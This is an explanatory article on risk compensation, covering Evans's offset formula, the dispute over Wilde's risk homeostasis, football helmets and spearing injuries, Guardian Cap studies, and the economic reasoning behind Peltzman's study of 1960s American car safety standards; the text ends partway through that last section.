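# Risk compensation: whether feeling safer makes football players, cyclists and drivers take more risks

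## What risk compensation means and how it is measured

Risk compensation is the hypothesis that people become less careful when they feel better protected and more careful when they feel exposed. If it is true, a safety measure improves safety less than its designers expect, because the people it protects trade some of the extra safety for other things they want, such as speed or comfort. Gibson and Crooks described the idea in a 1938 paper on driving, before it had this name. They wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and leaves the same relative margin as before. About a decade later, Smeed agreed that people would nearly always tend to adjust in this way, but saw no reason why this should always cancel the benefit exactly. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of the benefit is lost.

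The highway-safety researcher Fred Mannering gives an everyday example in *Perspectives on highway safety*. He owns eight cars built between the 1960s and 2020. The newer ones brake by themselves in an emergency and keep their distance from the car ahead, and when he drives them he plays with the music on the dashboard screen. The old ones stop badly, so he feels that his life is in danger and watches the road. He does not drive the newer cars faster, but he pays less attention. People more often think of risk compensation as driving faster. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023), for example, describe a driver with a seat belt and an airbag who goes faster to save time and so endangers pedestrians and cyclists as well.

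Disputes about risk compensation often mix up three claims that need separate evidence. The first, which hardly anyone denies, is that some compensation occurs. The second, much stronger claim is that compensation is complete, because people adjust their behaviour until they are back at a level of risk they accept. This is the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. The third is that compensation makes a measure harmful, so that people would be safer without it. This can be true of a particular measure even if risk homeostasis is false. Mannering's fiddling with the music supports neither the second claim nor the third. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, defines compensation as behaviour in which one action lowers the real risk and induces another that raises it. It defines homeostasis as a supposed mental mechanism that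 holds perceived risk steady. People in the study stood closer to someone in a mask, but the compensation was "at best partial".

Behavioural adaptation is a broader term than risk compensation. It covers every change in behaviour that a safety measure triggers, including changes that make people safer (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). When riskier behaviour offsets the expected benefit of a safety rule, economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that it had cancelled out the gains from American car safety standards.

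### Evans's formula

All of these claims fit on a single scale. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, starts from the engineering effect, which is the fall in harm that a measure would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. Evans then writes:

actual change = (1 + f) × engineering effect

The number f represents road users' response. Suppose 1,000 people a year die in some kind of crash, and engineers expect a new device to prevent 200 of those deaths, or 20%. If it prevents only 120, or 12%, then 12 = (1 + f) × 20, so f is −0.4. Changed behaviour has cancelled 40% of the engineering effect, and this share is called the offset.

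| Value of f | Deaths, if engineers expect a 20% fall | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, say 0.25 | Fall by 25% | People become more careful, and the measure does better than expected |
| 0 | Fall by 20% | Behaviour makes no difference |
| Between 0 and −1, say −0.4 | Fall by 12% | Riskier behaviour cancels part of the benefit |
| −1 | Stay the same | Riskier behaviour cancels all of it |
| Below −1, say −1.25 | Rise by 5% | The measure does harm |

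Evans found possible examples for every row. Steel beams hidden inside car doors should have an f very close to 0, since most drivers do not know they are there. For partial compensation, he cites an experiment he and Herman ran on private roads. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car, and the experimenters set the stationary car to either strong or weak acceleration. Strong acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin if drivers had accepted the same gaps. They accepted shorter ones, which used up 0.37 seconds, or about three quarters, of the added margin and left the rest as extra safety.

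The clearest case of harm in Evans's chapter comes from a study of painted pedestrian crossings. Herms counted 177 pedestrians hit over five years at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the number hit per user was still about twice as high there. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more cautious. This is plausible, but casualty counts don't measure what the pedestrians felt.

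Evans mentions the American speed limit of 55 miles per hour, introduced in 1974, as a possible case of f above 0. Crash and casualty rates then also fell on roads where the limit had not changed, perhaps because slower driving had spread from the roads where it had. He does not insist on this explanation, because so much else changed in the same period.

The formula classifies results but does not identify their causes. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it implies a cause, and preferred "human behaviour feedback". Any error in the engineering estimate also affects f. If the device in the example could only ever have cut deaths by 15%, the same 12% fall gives an f of −0.2, and half of the apparent compensation came from the error in the estimate.

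### Wilde's theory and the dispute over it

Wilde set out risk homeostasis in 1982. His later summary, the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), opens with an imaginary cigarette half as deadly as existing ones. Smokers held back only by the danger would smoke twice as many. Fewer smokers would quit and more people would start, so deaths from smoking would rise. People would then compensate by giving up other unhealthy habits that they enjoyed less.

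At the centre of the theory is the target level of risk, the amount of risk that a person accepts in return for what an activity brings. Four things fix it:

- the expected benefits of risky behaviour, such as time saved by speeding
- the expected costs of risky behaviour, such as fines and repairs
- the expected benefits of safe behaviour, such as an insurance discount
- the expected costs of safe behaviour, such as lost time or an uncomfortable belt

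Hoyes points out in *Risk homeostasis theory* that, on this view, people accept danger for the benefits that come with it, not because they want danger for its own sake.

The rest of the theory describes a feedback loop. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target level. If the road feels safer than the target, they speed up or pay less attention; if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. The actions of all drivers over a year produce that year's accident rate, which affects how dangerous drivers think the roads are and so how they drive next. Wilde compares this with a thermostat. A poor thermometer or a slow furnace makes the temperature of a house swing up and down, but the average over time depends only on the setting. By the same reasoning, a better road or car can lower the accident rate only until people find out how safe it is. A lasting fall requires a lower target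 level of risk, and Wilde thought that rewards for accident-free work or driving were the most promising way to achieve this.

His best-known evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Motor insurance claims fell by 40%, then returned to normal over the next six weeks. Deaths also fell sharply, and returned to their old level or trend after one to two years, depending on the account. Wilde's explanation, in the ILO Encyclopaedia, is that drivers overestimated the new danger, took great care, and relaxed once they learned that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought. Iceland had the same experience when it changed sides. The geographer John Adams, in Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987), described the Swedish mood as "a national false sense of insecurity".

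Sweden's switch to driving on the right is good evidence that people compensate for feeling less safe by taking more care, but weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. Once drivers got used to the right-hand side, they no longer faced the special hazard of the change, so we would expect their extra caution to fade whether or not they had a preferred level of risk.

The main objection to risk homeostasis is that roads have become far safer. Evans points out that the American death rate per mile travelled was more than ten times higher in 1921 than in 1988. Even within the same period, the rate on some rural main roads was more than nine times that on urban Interstates. If drivers always returned to the same risk, differences of this size should not exist. Evans adds that most drivers surely know that junctions are more dangerous than the stretches between them, but they cannot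 make the two equally safe, just as a pilot cannot make landing as safe as cruising.

Wilde replied that his critics were using the wrong rate. He argued that deaths per hour on the road, or per head of population, should stay constant. Deaths per mile could still fall, because safer miles allow people to travel farther. By his count, American deaths per kilometre fell about ninefold between 1927 and 1987, while deaths per head showed no clear trend.

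Deaths per head are a fair measure for policy, since a country may care more about how many of its people die on the roads than about how far they travel. But this is a weaker defence of the theory, because American road deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by 2012 were less than half their 1960s level. The rates per hour and per head also cannot both stay constant if people spend more hours in their cars. It is also unclear how drivers would adjust their behaviour in response to a national death rate, since they cannot perceive it while driving.

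Wilde could answer that the target level of risk had changed, and he did allow that it falls when unemployment is high. But this makes the theory very hard to test. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, reports the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik's complaint that supporters can say the theory predicted the result if accidents stay level, and that the target changed if they fall. Unless the target can be measured independently, no accident record could count against the theory. Evans dismissively compared the debate to one about whether the earth is flat. Even without sharing his tone, one can accept that full compensation is not a general law of behaviour.

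Economists can explain partial compensation without assuming that people regulate risk as a thermostat regulates temperature. They assume that people want several things at once. Someone whose car becomes safer at no cost will typically keep some of the extra safety and trade the rest for a quicker journey. Vrolix notes that this reasoning does not determine how much safety is traded, which depends on each driver's preferences. Evans doubted that drivers weigh time against danger in this way. He mentions an August survey in Kuwait in which 30% of the people in cars had no particular destination and were driving around to keep cool.

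### When to expect compensation

Vrolix describes four conditions for risk compensation that James Hedlund proposed in a 2000 lecture reviewing the field. People must notice the safety measure, and it must affect how the task goes or how safe they feel. They must also have something to gain from being less careful, and they must be free to change how they act. Drivers have a good deal of freedom because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. Hedlund expected little or no compensation if any of the four conditions was missing. His conditions are rules of thumb and give no value for f, but unlike risk homeostasis, they rule out some responses. For example, a driver should not respond to a beam hidden in the door. Evans had found no invisible safety change that produced a measurable response.

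Elvik adds that people are more likely to compensate for a measure that prevents crashes than for one that reduces injuries in a crash. Drivers can feel better brakes at every stop, but an airbag does nothing until there is a crash. Evans attributes this difference to the risk of death on any one trip, which is so small that drivers hardly notice when it changes. He argues that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to hold down speeds. He grants that a driver would take great care in a car full of dynamite set to explode at the slightest bump, because death would then be a real possibility.

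Elvik also expects people to respond more strongly to a safety measure if they were already compensating for the hazard it removes. Drivers slow down on narrow roads, so they may speed up again when a road is widened. On two-lane highways in New South Wales, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, car speeds were 3.2 km/h higher for every extra 30 cm of lane width.

Automation changes the driver's task more than a wide lane does. A crash-avoidance system, such as automatic emergency braking, steps in only when a crash threatens. Partial automation, or Level 2, steers and controls speed continuously while the driver must watch the road. A driverless car, at Level 4, drives without anyone supervising from the driver's seat. Under partial automation, drivers may miss a danger because they feel protected. They may also miss it because of over-trust, the belief that a system can handle more than it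 can, or vigilance decline, in which people become worse at noticing rare events during long monitoring, even if they mean to stay alert.

### Why f is hard to measure

Researchers can look for risk compensation in people's behaviour or in outcomes such as crashes. Speeds and gaps between vehicles are quick to record, but it is hard to estimate deaths from them. Rumar and colleagues found that Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than those without, yet still had more grip in reserve. A study of speed alone would have suggested that the studs had failed. Crash counts measure harm directly, but differences in them may have causes other than behaviour.

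Self-selection is the most common problem. People who choose a safety device differ from people who do not, and a simple comparison attributes the effects of those differences to the device. Mannering gives the example of side airbags. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, estimated in 2004 that they reduced deaths by 45%. Its estimate fell to 37% in 2006, 31% in 2008 and 25% in 2010. Mannering attributes the decline to the safest drivers buying side airbags first and more ordinary drivers acquiring them later, though it could also be mistaken for drivers slowly learning to rely on their airbags. The bias can also run the other way. Holders of an American sports-car racing licence crash more on public roads than comparable drivers, which might mean that skill makes drivers more reckless, or only that reckless people apply for racing licences.

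Random assignment removes this problem, and road authorities can occasionally use it. In a Finnish study that Wilde cites, reflector posts were installed along 548 km of randomly chosen highway, and another 586 km was left unchanged for comparison. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and the accident rate per kilometre driven did not appear to fall. This is some of the better evidence for a large offset, because drivers did not choose the posts for themselves. But legislators do not assign national laws at random, and most of the evidence on laws comes from comparing the years before and after they took effect.

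Other things change between the years before a safety law and the years after it. Evans reports that in one Nigerian state motorcycle deaths rose from 5 in the two years before a helmet law to 18 in the two years after it, while the number of registered motorcycles grew by only a third. He questioned whether the law had really done such great harm, because better record-keeping could have produced some of the rise, the numbers were small, and far larger bodies of data on helmet laws indicated the opposite.

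Harm can also move to other people. If drivers use their extra protection to go faster, they put people outside the car at greater risk, so counting only driver deaths will overstate what the measure achieved. Mannering suspects that something like this is behind the 80% rise in American pedestrian deaths since their low in 2009, but he also regards increasingly large and heavy cars as a serious danger, and a national total cannot separate the two effects. Harm may also move from place to place. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, includes the argument on Wilde's side that accidents may increase at one location when engineers make another safer. To detect this, a researcher has to count casualties well beyond the improved stretch of road, but over a wide area the effect of one improvement soon can't be distinguished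 from all the other reasons accidents rise and fall.

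## Football helmets and head-first tackling

A safety measure can also move harm from one part of the body to another. The usual example is the American football helmet. Hard helmets are said to have protected players' heads so well that players began to tackle head-first and broke their necks instead. Some people call this the "football helmet effect", an informal label with no agreed definition. Good figures show that heads became safer while necks became less safe, but it is much harder to show that helmets changed how players tackled.

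### From leather to plastic

In football, defenders tackle the player with the ball to bring him to the ground, and his teammates use their bodies to block the defenders. Players often collide at a run when tackling or blocking. Smithsonian Magazine's *Leatherhead to Radio-Head* traces the helmet back to 1893, when a navy player had a shoemaker sew him a moleskin hat with earflaps because his doctor had warned that another hard knock to the head could cause "instant insanity". A few players wore soft leather caps in the early 1900s, and hardened leather followed in the 1920s. John T. Riddell introduced a plastic helmet in 1939. Helmets became compulsory in 1943, but wartime shortages kept most players in leather until the late 1940s. Helmets gained a bar across the face in 1955, and by 1962 nearly every player in the professional National Football League (NFL) wore some kind of face mask.

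Plastic helmets had strong opponents, who argued that the hard surface endangered other players more than it helped the wearer, and some coaches would not allow them, according to Football Archaeology's *Wilson's 1955-56 Catalog and the Future of Face Masks*. Players with plastic helmets used their heads more recklessly. A plastic helmet in the face also hurt more than a leather one, so players wanted masks, which then gave them another hard surface to hit with. According to a later Football Archaeology piece on tackling rules, many coaches taught players to hit with the face mask and to spear, which means to strike an opponent with the crown of the helmet.

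Head-first play is older than the hard helmet, though. The journalist Matt Chaney collected newspaper reports of it from the 1880s onwards (Chaney, 2016, *Football Helmets, 'HEADS UP' THEORY and Brain Disease, 1883-1962*). The college players' association banned butting in 1883, but referees hardly enforced the ban, and the rule makers dropped it in 1890. Yale's teams were notorious for butting. In 1899 a San Francisco newspaper admired a player who "smashes forward head down, low and with terrific force". A Chicago newspaper of the same decade thought that the new nose guards and ear pads made a player "feel more secure from hurt", so the idea behind risk compensation is much older than plastic helmets. Players were already ramming each other with little or nothing on their heads, so hard helmets could at most have made the practice more common or more violent. The newspaper reports give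 no counts to show by how much.

Halfway through the 1961 season, 18 high school and college players had died of football injuries, three quarters of them to the head or neck, and doctors were warning of the danger. One of the players, an Indiana schoolboy, had dived head first at the ball carrier. Sports Illustrated's *18 Football Deaths* (1961) noted that many players used their hard helmets as weapons. But Richard Schneider, a neurosurgeon at the University of Michigan, was more worried about the face guard, which often stuck out three inches or more. When an opponent grabbed it or hit it from below, the helmet tipped back and its rear edge drove into the neck, which could fracture or dislocate the vertebrae. Schneider wanted manufacturers to shorten or remove the guard and put a softer flap at the back of the helmet.

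If face guards were levering necks apart, as he proposed, helmets could cause more neck injuries without players becoming more careless or changing how they tackled. Deciding between the two explanations required records of how each injury had happened.

### Torg's injury registry

The physician Joseph Torg and his colleagues set up the National Football Head and Neck Injury Registry in 1975. Coaches and trainers across the country reported injuries that involved a fracture or dislocation, or that led to surgery, more than 72 hours in hospital, permanent paralysis or death. The researchers also collected cases going back to 1971 and tried to work out how each injury happened. They compared the injuries from 1971–75 with those in an earlier survey covering 1959–63.

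Between 1959–63 and 1971–75, bleeding inside the skull fell by 66% and deaths from head injury fell by 42%, while neck fractures and dislocations rose by 204%. In the earlier period, serious head injuries were two to three times as common as serious neck injuries, according to *Football helmets* (Corwell, 2014). By the early 1970s, neck injuries were two to four times as common as head injuries. The CDC's *Football-Related Spinal Cord Injuries Among High School Players* gives rates for spinal cord injuries in the neck of 0.7 per 100,000 players in 1959–63 and 1.6 in 1971–75. The second rate fits the registry's raw numbers, which show that 99 players became permanently quadriplegic (paralysed in all four limbs) over five seasons, with about 1.275 million people playing each season.

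These figures compare early hard helmets with later, better ones, rather than leather with plastic. By 1959 plastic had been the usual material for years, and face bars had been around since 1955. The figures also come from a retrospective registry and an older survey, which may have missed different numbers of cases. Only a very large difference in reporting could produce a threefold rise in neck fractures, but the exact percentages are less certain than people usually assume.

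The registry's data supported the battering-ram explanation of how the injuries happened more than Schneider's. Spearing accounted for 52% of the injuries that caused permanent paralysis in 1971–75, and more than 70% of the paralysed players had been making a tackle (Rose, 1986, in *Rules Change Said To Reduce Football Injuries*). Almost half of the cases, however, had some other cause.

Spearing is so dangerous to the neck because of axial loading, according to NCAA News (2005). The neck normally has a slight curve, which helps it absorb shock. When a player lowers his head a little, the curve disappears and the bones form a straight column. If the top of his helmet then hits someone, his head stops while his trunk keeps moving, compressing the spine between them. In the laboratory, a neck breaks or dislocates at less than 150 foot-pounds (about 200 joules) of energy, and a running player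 can have ten times that much.

A better helmet does little to prevent neck injuries in head-first tackles. It spreads and softens the blow to the skull, but the neck still has to stop the rest of the body. NOCSAE, which sets American helmet standards, warns in its *Statement on Shared Responsibilities in Reducing Sports Related Injuries* that no helmet can protect the neck. According to the statement, the tackler had his head down in 35 of 49 catastrophic neck injuries that players suffered while tackling between 1977 and 1989.

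### The 1976 ban and Heck's films

In 1976 the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) and the national high school federation banned spearing. Players could no longer deliberately strike a runner with the top of the helmet, or use the helmet to butt or ram an opponent. The penalty in college football was 15 yards. Rose, citing a paper by Torg's group, reports that cases of permanent quadriplegia in high school and college football fell from 34 in 1976 to 5 in 1984, and neck fractures and dislocations fell from 110 to 42. Among high school players, the CDC reports that the rate of quadriplegia fell from 2.2 to 0.4 per 100,000.

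Starting from 1976 somewhat exaggerates the ban's effect. The five previous seasons had 99 cases, or about 20 a year, so 34 was unusually high, unless the registry missed many cases from the years before it existed. Measured from 20, the fall to 5 is about 75% rather than 85%. The NCAA rule also dates from January 1976, so those 34 players were apparently injured after it took effect. Still, a fall of three quarters is very large, and serious injuries did not return to their old level. Head and neck injuries killed 36 high school and college players in 1968, according to NOCSAE. For 2005–2014, the CDC's *Traumatic Brain and Spinal Cord Fatalities Among High School and College Football* gives an average of 2.8 deaths a year from brain and spinal cord injuries.

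The athletic trainer Jonathan Heck watched films of one New Jersey high school team, nine games from 1975 and nine from 1990, and concluded that the rule against spearing had apparently not reduced it. He counted one spear for every 2.5 plays in 1975 and one for every 2.4 in 1990 (Heck (1996), in *The incidence of spearing during a high school's 1975 and 1990 football*). In both seasons ball carriers speared more than 14 times a game and tacklers more than 26 times.

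Officials also did little to enforce the rule. Heck surveyed 100 football officials in New Jersey, and 41% had made no recent call for spearing (Athletic Business' *Spinal Gap*). If around 40 spears a game was normal, even officials who occasionally called one left almost all of them unpenalized.

Results from one school can't show what happened across the country. Its coaching may have stayed the same in both years while other schools changed, and with only nine games a season, chance could have had a large effect. But some wider evidence suggests that banned techniques survived. *Spinal trauma and symptoms in high school football players*, by Gerberich, Priest and colleagues, reports a survey of 103 Minnesota teams in which as many as 40% of the players still used butt-blocking and face-tackling. These players were more likely to have symptoms of spinal injury. The survey relied on reports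 from players and coaches and also asked about hitting with the front of the helmet, so it doesn't replicate Heck's count, but it makes it less likely that his school was an exception.

Paralysis became much rarer even though Heck found players spearing as often as before. This may be partly because a spear hardly ever breaks a neck. At the high school rate of 1976, a squad of 50 would expect one case of quadriplegia in about 900 seasons, while Heck saw more than 40 spears in a single game. The number of paralysed players therefore depends on a tiny and unusually dangerous fraction of the hits, which coaches could have reduced without changing Heck's total. After the ban they told players to "see what you hit", and a player who looks where he is going keeps some curve in his neck even if his helmet hits first. Heck also found that tacklers in 1990 speared less often on their own initiative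 and more often when the ball carrier was spearing too. This is slight evidence of such a change, but Heck's count doesn't measure how dangerous the hits were.

Heck's result also weakens the usual account of the years before the ban. If injuries can fall by three quarters while spearing stays level, injury counts are a poor guide to how often players spear. The 204% rise in neck fractures may mean that players speared much more often, or that they speared about as often but harder or in a worse posture. No film study like Heck's compares the 1930s with the 1960s, so we can't tell which.

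### Feeling safer, or feeling no pain

Football in the 1960s met all four of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. The helmet was obvious to players, it changed how a collision felt, players had much to gain from hitting harder, and the rules allowed it until 1976. The athletic trainers' professional body treats this explanation as settled. In *National Athletic Trainers' Association Position Statement*, Swartz, Register-Mihalik and colleagues (2022) write that spearing began and persisted because hard shells gave players a false sense of security.

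Torg's registry recorded injuries, not what players believed about their safety. A simpler explanation is that the helmet made an effective tackle much less painful. Professional players line up head, neck and torso to deliver the most force, according to *Concussion in Professional Football* (2012), a study of the striking player in NFL collisions. Tackling this way with a bare head or a thin leather cap hurts the tackler immediately, and a hard helmet prevents most of that pain. A player could therefore start tackling head-first without thinking about danger, just as someone might kick harder in boots than in bare feet.

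Risk compensation requires people to be less careful because they feel protected, so it matters whether helmeted players felt safer or just felt less pain. An economist might ignore the difference, since pain and danger both deter head-first hits and the helmet reduces both. The difference also affects how to prevent spearing. If players thought the helmet protected their necks, telling them about axial loading should have helped a lot. If they hit with their heads because it worked and did not hurt, they would need some other reason to stop. Most players would never see a teammate paralysed, so they would learn very little about the danger from experience.

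A player who spears because his coach drilled him to do so is not adjusting his own behaviour to a risk he perceives, though the coach may be making that adjustment for him. Some coaches clearly valued aggressive play. When Athletic Business asked coaches at 16 Louisiana schools about a free safety video on blocking and tackling, only two said they had shown it to their players, and six thought it would make the players less aggressive.

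Removing players' helmets is one way to test how helmets affect behaviour. Swartz and colleagues describe randomised trials of a programme in which players practise tackling without helmets through a progression of rugby-based drills. College players did the drills twice a week in the preseason and once a week after that, and took 30% fewer blows to the head over the season. High school players trained more often but benefited less, and mainly in games around the middle of the season. Swartz has a commercial interest in the programme, since he registered its name as a trademark.

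The position statement attributes the result to risk compensation, because players without helmets instinctively keep their heads out of the way. The result fits that idea only partly, since the college players wore their helmets again in games. If players simply adjusted to whatever protection they were wearing, they should have gone back to tackling head-first as soon as they put their helmets back on. It seems more likely that they had learned a different way of tackling and kept using it, at least for a season. Extra tackling practice may also have produced some of the benefit. Hitting with a bare head is both more painful and more dangerous, so the trials cannot separate the effect of pain from that of fear of injury.

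How much of the helmet's benefit was lost depends on which injuries one counts. For the head alone, the later helmets were a clear success, as cases of bleeding inside the skull fell by two thirds. Corwell's ratios allow a rough calculation for head and neck together. Suppose that for every 100 neck fractures and dislocations in 1959–63 there were 250 cases of bleeding inside the skull. The changes that the registry found would result in about 304 neck injuries and 85 bleeds, raising the total from 350 to 389. If bleeds had started out three times as common as neck injuries, the total would have stayed almost the same.

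In Evans's formula this corresponds to an f of about −1 or slightly less, if helmets caused all of the change and a bleed counts the same as a broken neck. Both assumptions are doubtful, because other things in football also changed over the twelve years, and about three in five of the neck fractures and dislocations of 1971–75 did not leave the player quadriplegic. Deaths from head injury also fell by 42%, so the better helmets did some good. But players became more likely to be paralysed, and a count of head injuries alone would have missed that.

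### Padded covers

If hard shells encourage players to hit with their heads, an obvious remedy is to make the outside soft. Sports Illustrated's *Football Injuries* (1954) described a helmet with padding on the outside to protect "the other guy", which the Cornell University team was then trying out. Cornell's trainer said in 1961 that exterior padding had significantly reduced head injuries there. The modern version is the Guardian Cap, a soft padded shell that fits over an ordinary helmet. In 2022 the NFL required linemen, linebackers and tight ends to wear it in practice for the first part of the preseason. The league extended the rule to more practices and to running backs in 2023, and to most other positions in 2024, when it also began allowing the caps in games.

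The Guardian Cap's manufacturer says it absorbs 11 to 12% of the force of a blow, or about 20% when both players wear one. Measurements on the field have not confirmed this. Quigley, Hopfe and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Examination of Guardian Cap Head Impact Data Using Instrumented Mouthguards*, fitted seven college players with sensor mouthguards and recorded three workouts with caps and three without. Sinnott, Chandler and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of Guardian Cap Soft-Shell Padding on Head Impact Kinematics in American Football*, compared five college players who wore caps with five who did not over a season of practices. Neither study found a difference in the blows that reached the head, but with so few players, both could easily have missed a reduction of 10%. A New York Times article, quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does the Guardian Cap Prevent Concussions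 in Football Players*, reported that independent neurologists were still generally sceptical in February 2026.

The most favorable results for the caps come from the NFL itself. *An Analysis of Guardian Cap Use and Changes in the Concussion Rate* (Funk, Cormier and colleagues, 2025) compared preseason practices before and after the 2022 rule, using data from 2018 to 2023, excluding 2020. Among the positions that had to wear caps, the concussion rate fell by 54%, or by 62% after adjusting for other factors. This is a much larger drop than one would expect from padding that absorbs a tenth of the force, so the researchers looked separately at the 76 concussions that involved a blow to the helmet's shell, which the cap covers, rather than to the exposed face mask. They found no significant link between caps and these concussions.

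Seventy-six cases are not many. The padding may well have helped, but Funk and colleagues accept that it cannot explain the whole fall. Perhaps coaches ran gentler practices, or the odd-looking caps reminded players to keep their heads out of the way. This would be behavioural adaptation in the safe direction, an f above 0. That is a guess, but it fits these figures at least as well as the idea that caps made players more reckless in practice.

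High school players saw no such benefit. In *The association between Guardian Cap use during practices and sport-related concussion risk*, Hammer, Mosiman and colleagues (2025) followed 2,610 players at 41 Wisconsin schools through the 2023 season. Some schools had chosen to use the caps in practice and others had not.

| | Players with caps in practice | Players without caps | Relative risk (95% interval) |
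|---|---|---|---|
| Concussions per 1,000 practice exposures | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.04 (0.58 to 1.86) |
| Concussions per 1,000 game exposures | 4.80 | 4.22 | 1.13 (0.72 to 1.78) |

An exposure is one player taking part in one practice or game. The relative risks come from a model that adjusts for differences between schools, which is why the first is slightly above 1 even though the raw rate was lower with caps. The intervals are wide enough to be compatible with caps preventing a third of practice concussions, but not with a fall as large as the NFL's. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the high school cap has about 1.5 cm of foam, compared with 2.5 cm in the professional version.

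The game figures are a more direct test of risk compensation, because nobody in the Wisconsin study wore a cap in games. If practising in a cap had taught players to hit recklessly, those players should have had more concussions in games. They had slightly more, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Hammer and colleagues warn that feeling protected may make players more aggressive, but they did not measure aggression.

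The economists Kerianne Lawson Rubenstein and Todd Nesbit tested the same idea in the NFL. They suggest in *Concussed* that players learn riskier ways of tackling and falling while wearing caps in practice, then carry these habits into games played without caps. They used 7,613 entries from weekly injury reports for the 2021–22 to 2023–24 seasons, including 456 concussions. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in reported injuries among players who had to wear caps with the change among players who didn't have to, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

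At the positions with caps, concussions rose from 3.4% of injury reports before the rule to 5.4% afterwards. At the other positions they stayed at a little over 7%. A second analysis, which counted concussions directly, found about 0.07 more per team per game in the group with caps relative to the others. Rubenstein and Nesbit estimate that this amounts to about 36 extra concussions a season, in a league with roughly 200. They also checked knee and ankle injuries, which a padded cap should not affect, and found no significant change. The results changed little when they left out the teams that had already used caps in 2021.

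This result is worrying, and it does not conflict with the fall that Funk and colleagues found, because one study covers preseason practices and the other the regular season. But the data include only one season before the rule, 2021. If injury reports were spread evenly over the three seasons, the group with caps had about 46 concussion reports in that season and about 72 a year afterwards. Unusually few concussions in 2021 could explain much of the difference. Teams may also have become better at spotting concussions among linemen in particular, whereas a general improvement in diagnosis would have affected both groups. Rubenstein and Nesbit say that their results are "not causal", although they go on to argue that the caps gave players a false sense of security.

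The paper includes no observations of tackling, and the closest it comes is the opinions of coaches. Robert Saleh, then head coach of the New York Jets, thought that his players were using their helmets more in practice when they had caps on, and Matt LaFleur of the Green Bay Packers worried about false confidence. Other coaches welcomed the caps. Someone could settle much of this by watching the films, as Heck did, and counting how often players with and without caps hit with their heads.

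## The American car safety standards of the 1960s and Peltzman's study

Researchers can study how football players tackle by watching films, but they have had to judge from crash statistics whether new seat belts and padded dashboards made Americans drive worse. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, concluded in 1975 that they had, and that the federal safety standards had not reduced road deaths, though his reasoning has held up better than his figures.

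### Earlier versions of the idea

Opponents of compulsory safety equipment on trains were already using the argument in the nineteenth century, and Charles Francis Adams Jr. described the dispute in an 1879 book on railway accidents. The argument is convenient for anyone who would have to pay for the equipment, which is a reason to ask for evidence but does not make the argument false.

Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, explained why a driver might cancel the benefit of better brakes. They compared the clear road ahead, which they called the field, with the distance the car needs to stop, which they called the zone. Driving begins to feel dangerous when the zone is nearly as long as the field, so drivers try to keep the ratio between them steady. Suppose a driver who needs 30 metres to stop likes to have 60 metres clear. If new brakes cut the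 stopping distance to 20 metres, the driver feels comfortable with 40. The ratio is the same, but the spare distance has shrunk from 30 metres to 20, which leaves less time to react to a surprise. Taken literally, this implies that better brakes could make driving more dangerous. Real drivers seem to follow the rule less strictly, since those in Evans and Herman's experiment kept part of their added safety margin.

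The economists Lave and Weber raised the same possibility in 1970, in a cost-benefit study of the safety features on 1968 cars. According to Vrolix, they warned that drivers might give up some of the extra safety to arrive sooner. Keeler's *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993) credits them with first setting out the economic theory and Peltzman with developing it more fully.

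Road researchers and football doctors seem to have arrived at the idea of risk compensation separately. Gibson and Crooks published their paper a year before Riddell introduced his plastic helmet, and Torg set up his injury registry only in 1975, the year of Peltzman's study.

### The 1966 Act

About 38,000 Americans died in road crashes in 1960, and death rates rose over the next five years. A bestselling book by the lawyer Ralph Nader accused car makers of neglecting safety, and in September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for vehicles. The first head of the new safety agency, the physician William Haddon, treated crashes as a public health problem. He looked for ways to prevent crashes and to reduce harm during and after them.

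The agency issued 29 standards in 1968, according to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention that looks back at the origins of risk compensation. David Henderson, an economist writing for Econlib, lists the main features that became compulsory in the mid to late 1960s:

- seat belts for all occupants
- a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash
- a windscreen that resists penetration
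- a dual braking system
- a padded instrument panel

Of these, only the dual brakes help to prevent a crash. The others protect people once a crash has begun, and drivers do not notice them on an ordinary trip. Under Hedlund's conditions, a collapsible steering column should cause hardly any compensation. Peltzman's theory requires only that drivers know, at least roughly, that a crash has become less likely to kill them, not that they notice each device. If they did not know this, he would need another explanation for any change in their driving.

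### Safety and driving intensity

Peltzman described the driver as weighing "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills, against the probability of death, much as a worker weighs leisure against income. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter from an economics textbook, quotes the passage and adds quick starts, overtaking and searching for a song at the wheel as examples of intensity. Vrolix notes that another economist, Orr, extended the idea to parents who let small children stand in the front seat, and to people who drive while tired or drunk.

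The argument has four steps:

1. Drivers enjoy intensity or save time by it, but pay for it with a higher risk of death.
2. Equipment that makes crashes easier to survive lowers this price.
3. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, so drivers choose more intensity.
4. Crashes become more frequent but less deadly for the people inside the car. Pedestrians have no new protection, so more of them die.

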